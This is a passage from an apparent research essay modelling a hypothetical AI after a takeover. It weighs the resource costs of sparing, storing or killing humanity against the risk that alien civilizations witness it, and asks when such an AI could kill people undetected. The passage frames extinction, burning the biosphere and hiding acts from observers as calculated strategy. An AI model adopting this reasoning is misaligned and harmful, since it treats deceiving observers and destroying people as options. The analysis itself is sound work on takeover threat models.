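Turchin compares the options by mass. He allows ten tons of habitat per person, so a space station for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tons, less than one part in 100 billion of the solid matter easily available in the inner solar system. A base for a small group would need several thousand tons or less, and humanity's data would fit in a few milligrams of advanced computing material. Preserving the whole planet would deprive a young AI of far more material than any other option, because Earth contains about half of that solid matter.

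These figures suggest that keeping only a remnant would save the AI a great deal, but they leave out the delay, which is the largest part of Greenblatt's estimate. Keeping a remnant would shorten that delay somewhat too, because the AI could collect a few thousand people much faster than eight billion. If witnesses only want to see that humans still exist, the AI has little reason to spare the rest.

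Any living population could evolve a great deal before the AI met another expander. If that meeting is 200 million years away, about eight million human generations will pass first. Our own ancestors 200 million years ago were small early mammals. Unless the AI controlled how the remnant reproduced, the creatures it eventually showed to a witness might resemble humans as little as we resemble those mammals. AI 2027 describes an AI that makes such changes deliberately, breeding human-like creatures that differ from humans as corgis differ from wolves and enthusiastically approve of everything it does. Scans don't evolve, so an AI that wanted to show what humans had been like would probably keep some even if it also kept people.

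### Outrunning the witnesses

Raising the expansion speed from 0.9c to 0.99c cuts the share of the light sphere that lies outside the AI's colonized region from 27% to 3%. An AI with something to hide might therefore seem to have a strong reason to expand faster.

But the AI already has a much stronger reason to expand faster. Without rivals, the faster front would eventually reach about 19.4 billion galaxies instead of 14.6 billion, a gain of a third. Each probe would need about 4.7 times as much kinetic energy, which is a small sacrifice for billions more galaxies.

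The gain from avoiding witnesses is tiny by comparison. If sparing humanity satisfies them and takes a billionth of the AI's resources, the AI should never give up more than a billionth to avoid them. An AI that has already killed everyone can no longer spare humanity. In the worked example, it stands to lose about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ of its resources to 15 witnesses, but that loss is still about 20,000 times smaller than the gain in galaxies. Going from 0.99c to 0.999c would still bring in 2.7% more galaxies, so resources remain the main reason to expand faster even near the speed of light.

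Expanding faster would let the AI preempt more latecomers, but it would also meet more of its equals, which are the witnesses that matter most. If a rival starts at the same time and expands at 0.9c, an AI that raises its own speed from 0.9c to 0.99c can meet it from 5% farther away. That raises the expected number of such meetings by about 16%.

Soares's argument about burning the biosphere also depends on speed, because a faster start would let the AI reach more galaxies. He recalls, but has not rechecked, that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If burning it gave the AI a ten-day head start, Ord's rate of loss implies a gain of about a tenth of a galaxy, which is still billions of stars. An AI with no reason to keep humans would burn the biosphere to gain them.

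### Why uncertainty favours waiting

An AI that spares people can change its mind later, but one that kills them without keeping copies can't. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in 1974, using the example of whether to build on wild land. Building destroys the wild land for good, while waiting allows a better-informed decision later. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should count the loss of that option against building, even if it is indifferent to risk.

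Suppose sparing people uses a billionth of the AI's resources. The AI sees a 1% chance that witnesses will reward it with a millionth of its resources for sparing them, and a 1% chance that witnesses will take away the same amount for doing so. If it had to decide permanently now, the two possibilities would cancel, and it would kill people to save the billionth. But if it can wait to learn which witnesses it faces, it can keep people alive in the first case and kill them in the second, provided that witnesses who dislike humans would accept a late killing. Waiting is then worth 1% of a millionth of its resources, ten times what sparing people uses.

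Turchin advises an AI to postpone irreversible acts until it has finished improving itself or has completely explored the universe. He adds that checking whether any of his arguments is right might take the AI more computing power than it would gain from people's atoms. It could instead leave people alone and check the arguments once it controls a galaxy.

The AI could store people instead of sparing them, which greatly weakens this argument. Turchin himself suggests that an AI that must kill people should do it in "a potentially reversible way", by freezing their brains or scanning them, and recreate them when resources are more plentiful. If that works, the AI can keep most of the option without keeping anyone alive. It loses only what a scan can't restore, such as details the scan missed and a record of never having killed its makers. The value of waiting then depends on whether witnesses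 care about that record.

The AI may also resolve its doubts quickly. One reader of a letter to future AIs replied in the role of an AI that cares only about making squiggles. This AI would keep humans in some form while it was unsure of their use, but its top priority would be working out its best strategy, so people shouldn't expect the uncertainty to protect them for long. This is a good reply for questions the AI can answer by thinking. It is less good for the question of whether anyone lives in another galaxy, because the evidence takes millions of years to arrive.

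*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes using that delay by aiming a warning at Sun-like stars in Andromeda, about halfway between the galaxy's centre and its edge. The AI would have to wait five million years, the time light takes to travel there and back, to find out whether anyone there would respond. Until then it couldn't conclude that nobody was listening, and the post argues that this lowers the short-term payoff of killing people.

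Even silence after five million years would prove little, since listeners might choose not to answer. Probes travelling at 0.9c could inspect Andromeda and report back to Earth after about 5.3 million years, and their report would be more convincing.

The choice of target may matter less than the post suggests, however. If Greenblatt is right, the AI's main sacrifice in sparing humanity is a delay of about a month near the beginning. A reply from even the nearest star would take more than eight years, so the AI has to decide whether to accept that delay before it hears from anyone, whether humanity broadcasts to Andromeda, to a neighbouring star or not at all. A distant target helps mainly if the AI spares people at first and later looks for a reason to stop.

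### What an empty frontier would tell the AI

The AI gathers evidence about other civilizations as it expands. Suppose it gives even odds to a crowded universe, in which it expects three contacts in the first billion years, and to an empty one. If contacts are independent, the chance of having none in the crowded universe is e⁻³, or about 5%. By Bayes' rule, an AI that has met nobody after a billion years should lower its confidence in the crowded universe to

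0.5 × e⁻³ / (0.5 × e⁻³ + 0.5) ≈ 4.7%.

The change is slow at first and then very fast because, if rivals started when the AI did and spread at the same speed, the number that could have met it grows with the cube of the elapsed time. The table applies this to an AI expanding at 0.9c, ignoring the small effect of cosmic expansion over these periods. The last column is for an AI that starts with a much wider range of possibilities. This AI treats every order of magnitude for the density of rivals as equally likely, from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cubic billion light-years upward, much as Olson and Ord did for the rate at which human-stage civilizations appear.

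| Time without contact | Chance of a crowded universe, from even odds | Chance of ever meeting anyone, from a wide range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion years | 41% | 4.6% |
| 1 billion years | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| 1.5 billion years | 0.004% | 3.2% |
| 2 billion years | 4 in 100 billion | 2.8% |

An AI that considers only two possible densities of civilizations becomes almost certain that it is alone as it finds more empty space. If it considers a wide range of densities, each stretch of empty space rules out some of them but leaves others under which the first rival lies just beyond the explored region. Considering a wide range seems more sensible for an AI with no theory that reliably predicts the density, and its reason to keep people then fades only slowly.

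The AI learns something from not meeting aliens only where it expected to meet them. If it expected none within fifty million light-years, as in AI 2027, it would learn almost nothing from meeting no one in the first 55 million years of expansion at 0.9c.

News from the front also takes time to reach Earth. After a billion years of expansion, the front is 900 million light-years away, so an AI on Earth that decides people's fate would learn that the frontier is empty only 900 million years later.

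By then, killing people would save the AI very little. It would already have accepted the initial delay, so it would recover only the resources it was still using for people, perhaps one star. Suppose that after two billion years the two-possibility AI expects eleven neighbours if the universe is crowded after all. With the other inputs from the worked example, its expected benefit from keeping people is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its resources. That would be far too small to justify the initial delay, but it is about 40,000 times the upkeep if the upkeep is 10⁻²⁰ of the AI's resources. The upkeep would exceed the expected benefit only after about 2.3 billion years.

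### When the reprieve could end

Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction covers only the first 300 years after a takeover, so it leaves out cases where the AI spares humanity at first but stops doing so later. In a crowded universe, the obvious time to stop is after the AI has met all its neighbours and settled its borders, because it may then have secured its treaties and no longer need to prove its good character.

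The neighbours could expect the AI to kill people as soon as the last border was settled. In that case, the survival of humans until then would show only that the AI behaved well while it needed their approval. The neighbours could ask it to hand over some people as part of a settlement, or make future trade depend on regular evidence that humans were still alive. A neighbour that cared about humans might buy them, and their survival would then no longer depend on the AI.

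Expansion helps the AI judge when the last civilization that could observe it has appeared. If it stayed at home, new civilizations could arise around it for as long as stars kept forming, and it could never be sure that no more would appear. Once it has filled its territory and met a neighbour on every side, new observers can arise nearby only among its own colonies, if they have drifted away from its goals.

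Even then, the AI has a reason to keep people as long as neighbours could learn of their deaths and respond. The expansion of the universe will eventually make that impossible. The comoving distance that light from Earth can still reach is now 16.5 billion light-years, and it shrinks by about half every 12 billion years. If Earth lies at the centre of a territory of the size Hanson estimates, light leaving its neighbourhood can no longer reach the border after roughly 75 billion years for the smallest territories and 42 billion for the largest. The Sun will have burned out long before then, so any surviving people would live around another star. If the AI killed them after that date, no neighbour would find out, unless some of the people had lived closer to the border.

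If the AI keeps finding no one, the chance of a first meeting shrinks as the front approaches its limit. For an AI that started with the wide range of densities, that chance is about 0.05% after 60 billion years, when the front has covered 90% of the volume it will ever reach, and 0.005% after 100 billion years.

Turchin argues that the AI would never have a reason to end the reprieve, because the more it owns, the less it gains in relative terms from people's atoms. He admits that he is comparing two very small quantities, but holds that the benefit of keeping people will always be larger. That seems too strong, because an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible cares how many it can make from a star, and owning billions of galaxies doesn't reduce that number. Better technology might even let it make more from the star later. But the benefit of keeping people can fall to zero if nobody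 who could reward the AI will ever learn what it does.

An AI in that position might still hesitate because of simulators or civilizations it can never contact. It could deal with part of that doubt by scanning everyone before it took their star.
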